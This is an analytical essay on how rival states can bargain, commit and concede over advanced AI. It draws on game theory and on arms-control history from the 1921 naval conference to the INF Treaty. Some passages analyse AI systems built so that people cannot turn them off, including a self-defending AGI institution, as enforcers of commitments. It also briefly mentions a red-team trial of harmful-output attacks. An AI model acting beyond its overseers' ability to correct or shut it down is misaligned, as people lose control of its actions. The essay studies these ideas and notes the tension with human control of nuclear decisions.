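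The assurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon stop using waivers to keep its most secret programs from most of Congress when those programs involve weapons derived from AI. They recognize that such a rule could make rivals think the weapons were coming, but they expect it to do more good than harm. In the example, suppose A's acceptance of the penalty led B to put the chance that the United States was close to an advantage at 90% instead of 50%. The danger would then rise to 13.5%, more than if A had done nothing.

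B's uncertainty will also shrink if the technology advances as its developers expect. Once B is sure that a decisive advantage is possible and that A is about to have it, A needs a penalty of 80 to keep B from attacking. Partial assurances are therefore most useful early, and A should use the time they give it to build stronger ones.

### Whether binding oneself invites extortion

If a leading state can bind itself, rivals can also pressure it to do so. Patell and Guest worry that rivals might threaten war to extract commitments that go far beyond respect for their sovereignty, such as a promise to hand over technology. Rivals have no reason to demand such a promise if the leading state can't make it binding.

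In the game, A would give up as much as 10 to avoid an attack, so B could try to extort concessions. But B's threat is believable only while B fears being overrun. Once A has accepted a sufficient penalty, B gets 0 by waiting and −10 by attacking, so a threat to attack unless A concedes more is a bluff. A can protect itself by choosing a narrow promise and making it binding before B presents a list of demands. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also suggests favoring devices that, like contracts, need the consent of all parties. These may be harder to use for coercion than devices that one side can use alone, though a government may agree to a great deal under threat of war.

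This defense fails if B has a commitment device too. If B could bind itself to attack unless A handed over its technology, the threat would remain believable even after A was harmless.

### AI as a means of commitment

Advanced AI might give both sides a way to commit themselves. An AI that reliably followed agreed rules could conceivably enforce agreements between states, which no court can do. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and let it defend itself, it could pursue its assigned goals for millions of years. The paper claims only that this is feasible, and the powers would first have to agree on the goals.

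In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can cooperate if one can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does. AI systems could carry out conditional promises with many more contingencies than a treaty can list, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that they could help states consider many more binding agreements than negotiators can face to face. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, an AI might also commit to erasing private information it learns. An AI inspector that forgot everything except whether the leading state had complied would give that state much less reason to keep inspectors out.

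None of this works if A can turn the AI off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises this objection to commitments that depend on changing an agent's weights, since the user could shut the agent down. A could address this by giving the AI control of something A can't take back, but B would then have to verify that A had done so.

Better commitment also makes threats more believable. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AI systems could each lock in a demand before knowing what the other has done. In the original bargaining range, any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the stake is better for both sides than failure. If A's system commits to accept no less than 0.65 and B's commits to concede no more than 0.55, the talks fail even though both sides would have gained from either figure.

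DiGiovanni points out that the systems could make their demands conditional on each other's, which leaves room to adjust. But each might also refuse to look at the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If both refuse, they may again lock in incompatible demands.

A commitment made through AI is believable only to the extent that people can't intervene, so governments have a reason to remove people from the decision. But in November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI that could launch nuclear weapons to punish a broken promise would violate that understanding.

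## When to concede, and in what steps

A side usually wants to settle late if it expects to grow stronger and early if it expects to weaken. In the original example, the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7 of the stake for A. If A's chance of prevailing will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 within a year, the range will move to 0.7–0.9. A can therefore gain about 0.2 of the stake by delaying a settlement, if B doesn't attack first and A's forecast is right. Leads can disappear, as the US lead in multiple-warhead missiles did.

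B has the opposite interest, but a quick deal helps it only if the deal lasts. If A can reopen the terms next year, B gets one good year and then concedes what it would have conceded anyway. Durability can also delay a deal. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation between states as two linked problems, first bargaining over which deal to adopt and then enforcing it. Governments that care a lot about the future are easier to hold to a deal, because they lose more if it collapses. But they also bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for a long time. A permanent treaty on AI could therefore take longer to negotiate than a temporary one, even if both governments would keep it.

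### Settling before anyone knows who will win

Both sides may want to settle early if neither knows which way power will shift. Suppose A's strength, meaning the share it could get by bargaining, is 0.6 now and equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.3. The average stays at 0.6, so a government that cared only about its average share would gain nothing by settling now. Most governments probably fear a large loss more than they want an equally large gain. We can represent this simply by valuing each share at its square root, which makes going from 0.3 to 0.6 worth more than going from 0.6 to 0.9.

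| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a 60:40 split now | 0.775 | 0.632 |
| Wait, then divide according to strength | 0.748 | 0.576 |

Both do better with the fixed split, which works like insurance. A would accept any fixed share above 0.56, and B would give A up to about 0.67.

Once the outcome is known, one side can gain by leaving the deal. If A's strength rises to 0.9, A can leave and get 0.9 of the stake instead of 0.6. If it falls to 0.3, B can leave and get 0.7 instead of 0.4. In either case, the gain from leaving is 0.3, so the deal needs a penalty of at least that size to survive intact. The best time to agree on the penalty is at the start, when neither side knows which of them it will restrain.

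With a smaller penalty of 0.2 for leaving, the stronger side can use the threat of leaving to improve its share by only 0.1, so A ends up with 0.7 or 0.5 instead of 0.9 or 0.3. By the square-root measure, each side still keeps about 90% of what it gains from the fixed deal.

Optimism is a bigger obstacle to agreement. A prefers to wait if it thinks it has more than a 57% chance of rising to 0.9, and B prefers to wait if it thinks A has more than a 61% chance of falling to 0.3. If both are that optimistic, no fixed split will satisfy them. Evidence that one country is pulling ahead has a similar effect, because the leading country no longer needs insurance.

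### When a concession adds to the other side's power

Much of what the parties could trade in AI also changes how strong they will be in the next round. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this problem as two states dividing territory. In each period A demands a share x, and B accepts or fights. A's chance of winning, p(x), depends on how much A held in the previous period. If B fights at once, A has not had time to use its latest gain, but if B accepts, A enters the next period stronger. Both sides know that A can't commit to stop there.

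One might expect B to fight over the first demand. In fact B accepts it if it is small enough, and A chooses the largest demand that B will accept:

(1 − p(x_{t−1}))/(1 − δ) − c_B = (1 − x_t) + δ[(1 − p(x_t))/(1 − δ) − c_B].

The left side is the value to B of fighting now. The right side is what B keeps this period plus the value of fighting next period from a weaker position. If A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, then in the solution A takes an extra c_B(1 − δ)² each period. With δ at 0.9 and c_B at 2, that is 0.02. Starting from an even division, A takes everything in 25 periods without a war, because B never loses enough in one period to make fighting worthwhile.

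If the territory had no effect on power, A would demand an extra 0.2 at once and then stop. When a concession would strengthen A, B resists harder and gives up only a tenth as much at a time, but it loses more in the end.

The result of the concessions depends on how much a change in resources shifts the odds when the two sides are about equal. The table uses the same costs and again starts from an even division.

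| Effect on A's chance of winning of holding 10 points more | B's first concession | Where the concessions lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.036 | They level off as A approaches 0.90 |
| 10 points | 0.020 | A has everything after 25 periods |
| 20 points | 0.011 | The steps grow until A has everything |

The stopping point in the top row favors A so heavily because war would do B great harm and A makes all the offers. If B's loss from war were 0.5 instead of 2, the concessions would level off at 0.60. When the odds are very sensitive, as in the bottom row, the starting point determines which side concedes. If A had started with less than 0.30, A would have conceded instead of B.

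This result holds only if small concessions have small effects. Suppose A holds half the territory and has a 0.7 chance of winning a war that would reduce each side's payoff by 1. War is worth 6 to A, more than the 5 it gets by keeping half forever, so A will fight unless B offers something. Both sides would prefer giving A 0.65 permanently to war, since this would be worth 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B, and war is worth only 2 to B. But if any concession at all raises A's chance of winning to 0.9, A can demand everything in the next period. Conceding is then worth at most 0.5 to B, less than war, so B fights.

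Fearon suggests rivers, fortified borders and the Golan Heights as places where a small loss might cause a large jump in the other side's power. Such a jump can also happen if the parties can't divide the prize into small enough pieces. The most patient governments are then the most likely to refuse to concede, because they care most about what follows. When the two sides can generate power equally well, indivisibility leads to war only at moderate imbalances, because near equality neither side is dissatisfied enough to fight, and when one side already has nearly everything, the rest is not worth a war.

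Chips come closest to the gradual case. A government can deliver them in batches and stop if relations worsen, as Washington could with the H200s it licenses for sale to China. Rented computing power is even easier to withdraw. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in AI capability requires multiplying the compute used, so a country that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. That puts chips nearer the top row of the table, unless a batch is just enough for a training run that the buyer could not otherwise attempt.

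Handing over model weights is closer to a single jump than a series of steps, because the owner can't take them back and half of a model is not much use. A government could instead offer remote access, which it can limit and cut off, though a rival might train its own models on the answers. It could also wait to hand over the weights until newer models have made them less valuable. Research access falls in between. Laboratories can share ideas one at a time, but nobody can recall an idea, and a single method for automating research might be worth more than everything they had shared before. A cautious government would therefore start with concessions it can interrupt, such as remote access.

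### Exchanging in stages

Small steps also protect an exchange against cheating. Say each side could gain 10 by taking everything the other hands over and giving nothing back, and the continuing relationship is worth 3 to each. If they exchange everything at once, both will cheat. If they divide the exchange into n equal steps, cheating at any one step gains only 10/n, and each side keeps its word as long as that is no more than 3. Three steps would leave a gain of 3.33, so they need at least four, which reduces it to 2.5.

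The relationship also has to keep its value after the last step. Otherwise, the side that receives the final delivery loses nothing by cheating. Its partner can foresee this and will withhold the delivery, which makes the previous step the last one, and the same reasoning then rules out each earlier step. The final step can be worth no more than the relationship will be worth afterward, so the two sides need something left that both still want, such as trade or help with AI incidents.

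Slow detection has the same effect as larger steps. If B needs two steps to notice that A has stopped delivering, A gains 20/n by cheating, so the two sides need seven steps instead of four. Progress in AI could also raise the value of what each side can seize. If that value doubled while the value of the relationship stayed at 3, the remaining steps would have to be half as large.

If a relationship is losing value, that is a reason to make large concessions first, while it is still worth protecting. But doubts about the other side's honesty are a reason to start small, so that less is lost if that side cheats. The second consideration seems more important between Washington and Beijing, which trust each other very little.

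### Moving first without an agreement

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one of the Cold War rivals take the first step alone. It would announce a series of small conciliatory moves, invite the other side to reciprocate, and carry out the moves on schedule even without a promise in return. The moves would be easy to check and would leave the first mover able to retaliate. If the rival reciprocated, the first mover could go further. If the rival took advantage, the first mover would respond only to that action.

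The political scientist Andrew Kydd later worked out when such a move should change a rival's mind. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines a trustworthy state as one that would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, and an untrustworthy state as one with the opposite preference. A gesture builds trust if it involves losses that a trustworthy state would accept but an untrustworthy one would not. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions went further than an aggressive Soviet Union would probably have accepted.

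Suppose a government slows its AI developers down for six months. An honest government loses 2 in income and growth. A government that plans to exploit its lead loses 6, because it also gives up part of that lead. Being trusted is worth 4 to the honest government and 5 to the other.

| Length of the slowdown | Cost to an honest government | Cost to an exploitative one | Who slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
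| 3 months | 1 | 3 | Both, so the rival learns nothing |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 | Only the honest government |
| 15 months | 5 | 15 | Neither |

The six-month slowdown is informative because it burdens one government more than the other. Patell and Guest assume there is no such difference in their proof about sunk costs.

Osgood's first moves are small, so by Kydd's reasoning they may reveal little about the side that makes them. They may reveal more about the rival, since a government that won't match even a small step is probably not interested in larger ones. They also let both sides practice checking each other while the stakes are low.

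### The companies' calls to slow down

AI companies have been making moves of this kind since the summer of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes OpenAI's response that the world may need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future". OpenAI named no date, so it gave up almost nothing by taking this position.

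In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, without waiting for other companies. This resembled one of Osgood's opening moves. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising to admit evaluators on the same terms, while Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei but announced no policy. But according to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies are letting evaluators in without giving them the full access that employees have, to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between monitoring and secrecy in arms control.

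In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation for all frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier progress more generally. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the proposals would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

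Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

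The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training. The project is a nonprofit research group that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, so a small step is unlikely to satisfy it.

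The estimate measures how much time the delay gains for everyone, not how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. If competitors keep going, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a lead that is only a few months long, while dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. The delay could therefore be good evidence of Anthropic's intentions and still make hardly anyone safer.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches notes that nobody else saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, so the delay fails Osgood's requirement that a step be easy to check. The most credible evidence is in Anthropic's stock market prospectus, because a false statement there could have legal consequences. In October, a month before the essay, the company used it to tell investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. Investors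 did not seem to mind the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect its position. He had made the same accusation in October 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought at the time that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. In signaling terms, Sacks's point is that an insincere company would propose the same laws, because a large developer can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. This is a reasonable objection to treating the legislative proposals as a sacrifice. It is a weaker objection to the delay, which helps competitors, though a company might accept a six-week delay to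 make a favorable law more likely.

A company's restraint may reassure a rival government even less. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of China during any slowdown and supports tighter controls on chips. Beijing may see this as an attempt to keep the lead with less effort. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Xi dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, so no government backed the companies' offer.

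Washington may be able to slow down without giving up much. According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese developers learn so much from American releases. If American companies kept each model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have roughly six months' fewer new models to learn from. This strengthens the case for acting alone, since the benefits would not depend on China's response. But China would learn very little about American intentions from such a delay, since a government that meant to exploit its lead could easily do the same.

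Companies that want to match each other's steps need a way to measure them. In November OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining had improved, using a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other developers to do the same and proposed the measure as a basis for pacing. A limit based on that measure would miss improvements made after pretraining, so developers could respect the limit and still build much more capable models.

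### How an agreement should end

A government will accept limits more readily if it can see a way out, but it may use that way out once it is stronger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight arms control and environmental agreements handle this problem. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement, such as proof that it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a single member that wants to leave early.

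Finke assumes a limit on training compute similar to the one in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The parties would raise the limit gradually as the danger fell, so they would have to agree on what should trigger each increase. The table shows how Finke rates four possible triggers.

| Trigger for raising the limit | Accuracy in tracking the danger | Ease of verification | Freedom left to members |
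|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Triggers that are easy to verify tend to be less informative about the danger. A period without incidents under the limit, for example, is weak evidence about what would happen without it, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety is more relevant but hard to define. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

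Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. The precedent is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which measures to adopt. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so the AI limits would start immediately.

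A known end date weakens an agreement before that date arrives. Ignoring discounting, if cheating takes T months to detect and brings g a month on top of the deal's monthly value v, A does better by cheating once fewer than T(1 + g/v) months remain. With a six-month detection lag, that is the last 12 months if g equals v, and the last 30 if g is four times v. B can work this out and may want to leave even earlier. The members could reduce the problem by voting on an extension two or three years before the term ends.

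What happens if that vote fails also matters. If the limits lapse unless everyone agrees to extend them, a country that expects to win an unrestricted race can refuse, or demand concessions for its consent. If the limits continue unless everyone agrees to relax them, the country that is behind can do the same. A default between the two, such as a small automatic increase in the limit, would give each side less to gain from holding out.

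Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took four months, so members would have some chance of staying ahead. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

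This notice period favors the country that leaves. If A withdraws because it has become stronger, B has four months to respond, which is enough only if it can build as fast as anyone ever has. The fastest schedule for a planned data center of the largest kind is 12 months. A one-year notice period would protect B better but slow A's response to a threat from outside. The treaty could set different periods for the two cases, if its members could agree on which case applied. That might be hard, to judge by North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many other members still don't recognize.

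Free withdrawal would also remove the insurance that an early settlement provides. In the 60:40 example, A could sign while the outcome was uncertain, wait to see whether its strength rose to 0.9, and give notice if it did. B would be left with the losses and none of the gains. An agreement could prevent this by making members forfeit a deposit if they left for any reason other than developments outside the agreement.

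## Five arms negotiations and what became of their terms

Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington naval treaty at the end of 1936. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The nuclear deal with Iran required no notice when the United States withdrew in 2018. These three agreements and the failed talks of 1946 and 1986 allow a rough test of the theory. For each, we can ask who expected to gain strength, what each side could see, what made promises believable and when the concessions came.

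### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned a new generation of capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that navies then relied on to win wars. John Maurer writes in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that the American building program would have given the United States the strongest battle fleet by the mid-1920s. Japan was spending up to a third of its national budget on naval construction, according to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985). Its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had admitted to a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up.

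The United States, the country with the best prospects, made the first offer. On November 12, 1921, its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the opening session by proposing that all three navies stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. The United States would give up 15 unfinished ships on which it had already spent over $330 million, according to the speech printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

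| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships to scrap or cancel under Hughes's offer | 30 | 23 | 25 |
| Capital ships to keep under the offer | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Final limit on capital ships, in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Final limit on aircraft carriers, in tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

The first row uses Markle's count, which adds up to 78 ships. The Spectator (1921) reported 66, apparently leaving out 12 British and Japanese ships that nobody had started to build. The last two rows come from the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), and both reflect the 5:5:3 ratio. France and Italy also signed and were each allowed 175,000 tons of capital ships.

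The offer was weaker evidence of goodwill than it looked. Maurer finds that President Harding designed it largely for domestic politics. Henry Cabot Lodge, a senator and one of the American delegates, expected Britain and Japan to refuse, which would have put the blame on them and made it easier to get naval funding from Congress. A government that wanted a naval race could therefore have made the same offer. But once Hughes had made the offer in public, refusing became harder for the others. Japan's diplomats repeatedly warned Tokyo that the world would blame Japan if the conference failed.

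Japan wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one, and Hughes offered 60%. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, and at 60% it would be 67% stronger. The planners therefore thought the ten percentage points in dispute made the difference between winning and losing a war.

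Hughes knew more about Japan's position than Tokyo realized, because an American codebreaking office was reading its diplomatic cables. On November 28 the office intercepted instructions to seek 70%, then fall back to 65%. If necessary, the delegates could accept 60%, provided that Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers limited their Pacific fortifications. Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, calls the office's work at the conference its most celebrated achievement. Markle thinks this work confirmed Hughes's position but did not change it. Hughes had told the American ambassador in Tokyo on November 27, the day before the intercept, that he would stand by his original proposal, which supports Markle's view. The ambassador had also reported that the Japanese government would probably not support an extreme position. The cables may still have helped Hughes to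 hold out in December, when Tokyo gave up its demand for 70%.

In return, the three powers froze their fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little by including the Philippines and Guam, because senators had privately warned that Congress would not pay to fortify them. Kato valued this concession highly because the Japanese public had heard rumors that the Americans were spending vast sums there. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that Japan emerged dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Britain made sure that the freeze on its own possessions began at 110 degrees east, which left it free to fortify Singapore.

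The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. Each government also had to tell the others when it laid a keel and how large the ship would be. Scrapping was hard to reverse. The navies had six months to make the condemned ships unfit for war, for example by removing the guns, and another year to finish destroying them.

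Timing mattered too. Maurer estimates that within another year several American ships would have been more than half built and politically harder to scrap. Japan insisted on keeping the nearly finished *Mutsu*, so the United States kept two new battleships of its own and Britain gained the right to build two. As a result, the final limits were 5% higher than Hughes had proposed.

The powers did not agree on a total limit for cruisers or submarines, and the competition moved to those vessels. Maurer considers this race much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been. Hughes had not proposed limiting naval aircraft, because commercial planes were too easy to convert to military use, and twenty years later Japanese aircraft attacked the American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

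Japan's promise depended heavily on Kato, who had overruled his own naval experts to accept 60%. He died in August 1923, the month the treaty took effect. In the same collection, Sadao Asada describes how Kato's opponents gained influence in the naval staff, and how Japan adopted a new defense policy that year with the United States as its main potential enemy. The problem of changing leaders arose almost at once, although the treaty survived for another 13 years.

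On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito objected to the ratio and denied that Japan meant to build up its navy. This was cheap talk, and Japan later built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world, in great secrecy. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. The treaty had postponed a battleship race for about 15 years. Goldstein and Maurer argue that it also helped make Britain and the United States slow to rearm in the 1930s, so honoring the limits for longer did not necessarily make a country safer.

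### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, though declassified figures show that it had just nine in the middle of the year. The Soviet Union was expected to grow stronger. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and American guesses about how long it would take ranged from about five years to twenty. The United States therefore had a reason to settle early, as a weakening side usually does.

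Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American offer on June 14. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would have the right to inspect any country. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

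Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. A system of control would come later.

Each proposal required the other side to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its program while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm.

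Destroying the bombs would not have made the two countries equal, because American scientists would still have known how to build more. If the agreement had collapsed a year later, the United States could have rearmed long before the Soviet Union produced its first bomb. The American promise to disarm was therefore worth less to Moscow than many Americans thought, even if it was sincere.

Soviet spies had also supplied detailed information about the American bomb, while Washington knew little about the Soviet project. The Americans would therefore have learned much more from inspection than the Soviets would, including the locations of factories that American bombers might attack. Inspection to catch cheaters would also have exposed targets, and this trade-off was already severe.

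Exchanging concessions in stages would have been of limited help. The United States could have given up its nine bombs one at a time, but inspectors would have needed access to most of the Soviet Union before they could say with any confidence that it had no secret program. Moscow would therefore have given up much of its secrecy at the start and received the most valuable American concessions at the end.

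The American government also continued to act as if it expected to keep its weapons. On July 1, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, it tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The test showed that its arsenal worked, but made its offer less reassuring.

At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the vote achieved nothing, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Neither side had made the concession the other most wanted. The United States expected its monopoly to last longer than it did, and the Soviet Union preferred not to bargain until it had its own bomb.

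A better offer might also have failed. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have given up the bomb on any terms that allowed serious inspection. The order of steps explains why this plan was so unattractive to Moscow, but it may not have been the deciding factor.

### SALT I, 1969–72

By 1969 the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in the number of long-range nuclear missiles, and each government had begun to worry that the other's missile defenses would weaken its ability to retaliate. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November and produced two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972.

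The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a later protocol reduced this to one site. Limits were easier to accept because neither side had much to give up. The technology was expensive and might not work, and the American program had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie. The program still had bargaining value because Moscow could not be sure that Congress would keep resisting it.

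The second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 launchers on land, compared with 1,054 for the United States, and also got the higher limit for missiles on submarines. The United States accepted these terms partly because it had more bombers and was well ahead in multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads to different targets.

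The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began to deploy them in June 1970. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution asking the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend the deployment of new offensive and defensive weapons. The two governments discussed a MIRV ban that spring, but each proposed a version that suited it. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, but allow production. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing.

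The two versions would have had very different effects. The United States had already done many of its tests, so a ban on testing would have preserved its lead. The Soviet Union had done none and could not catch up without testing. The United States could not have verified a ban on production without inspectors on Soviet missile bases, which the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept.

This was largely a problem of verification. Both countries had satellites that could count missile silos, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, but satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. They could observe flight tests, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to check if they had agreed to one before the Americans started testing. By the time they were negotiating seriously, the Americans had learned most of what they needed and the Soviets had not.

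The American lead in MIRV testing lasted five years. The Soviet Union began tests in 1973 and soon deployed the weapons on missiles that were often larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. By the early 1980s it had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, which could carry up to ten warheads each. That made about 3,000 warheads, or nearly three for each American land-based missile. Many American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of those missiles in their silos.

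Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the military wanted MIRVs in part to overwhelm Soviet defenses, and nobody knew in 1970 whether Moscow would agree to limit those defenses. The ABM Treaty did limit them, which made this argument for MIRVs much weaker, but by then the United States had already deployed the missiles.

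The deal therefore depended on an advantage that would soon disappear. The United States had accepted fewer launchers because it had more warheads on each one. When the Soviet Union caught up in warheads, it still had more launchers. This was another reason to settle early, but American leaders would first have had to believe that their lead would end.

### Reykjavik, 1986, and the INF Treaty, 1987

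In March 1983 President Reagan announced a program, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop defenses, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles. If it worked, it could have shifted power toward the United States far more than the defenses that the ABM Treaty limited. Nobody knew whether it would work or when they would find out.

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met at Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. They came close to agreeing on a 50% cut in long-range nuclear weapons within five years and on removing medium-range missiles from Europe. In the last session they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree to any of this only if the United States kept its work on space-based defenses in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

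An unproven weapon can block a deal even if it probably won't work. Suppose Gorbachev thought SDI had a one-in-five chance of working, and that a working system would raise the American chance of prevailing by 60 percentage points. The expected shift would be 12 points. Under Powell's condition, that is just enough to prevent a deal between very patient states if fighting destroys 10% of the stake. Deep cuts would have made the problem worse for Moscow, because a defense is more likely to work against few missiles than against many.

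Reagan tried to solve the commitment problem by promising to share the technology once it was ready. According to the meeting records, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. His doubt was reasonable, because another president would have had to keep the promise years later.

Both leaders also treated the same uncertainty as a reason not to compromise. Reagan believed the limits would kill a program that might one day protect the country from nuclear war, and Gorbachev feared what the program might become without them. Better information could have helped, but in April 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society judged that scientists would need at least ten more years of research to learn whether the lasers and particle beams could work.

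Gorbachev had by then stopped waiting for an answer, and on February 28, 1987, he announced that the Soviet Union would negotiate over medium-range missiles separately from SDI. Earlier that month, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had recommended this kind of separation, arguing that SDI would never be effective against a well-armed opponent. Medium-range missiles had little to do with defenses in space, so Moscow could give them up without becoming much more vulnerable if SDI succeeded.

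Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The United States had proposed a ban on medium-range missiles in 1981, when few people expected the Soviets to accept. Maurer compares that proposal to Hughes's offer of 1921, because in both cases a refusal would have strengthened American support for more weapons. The Soviets walked out of the talks when American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983. They made their main concession after the United States had deployed missiles it could trade, and under Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the military.

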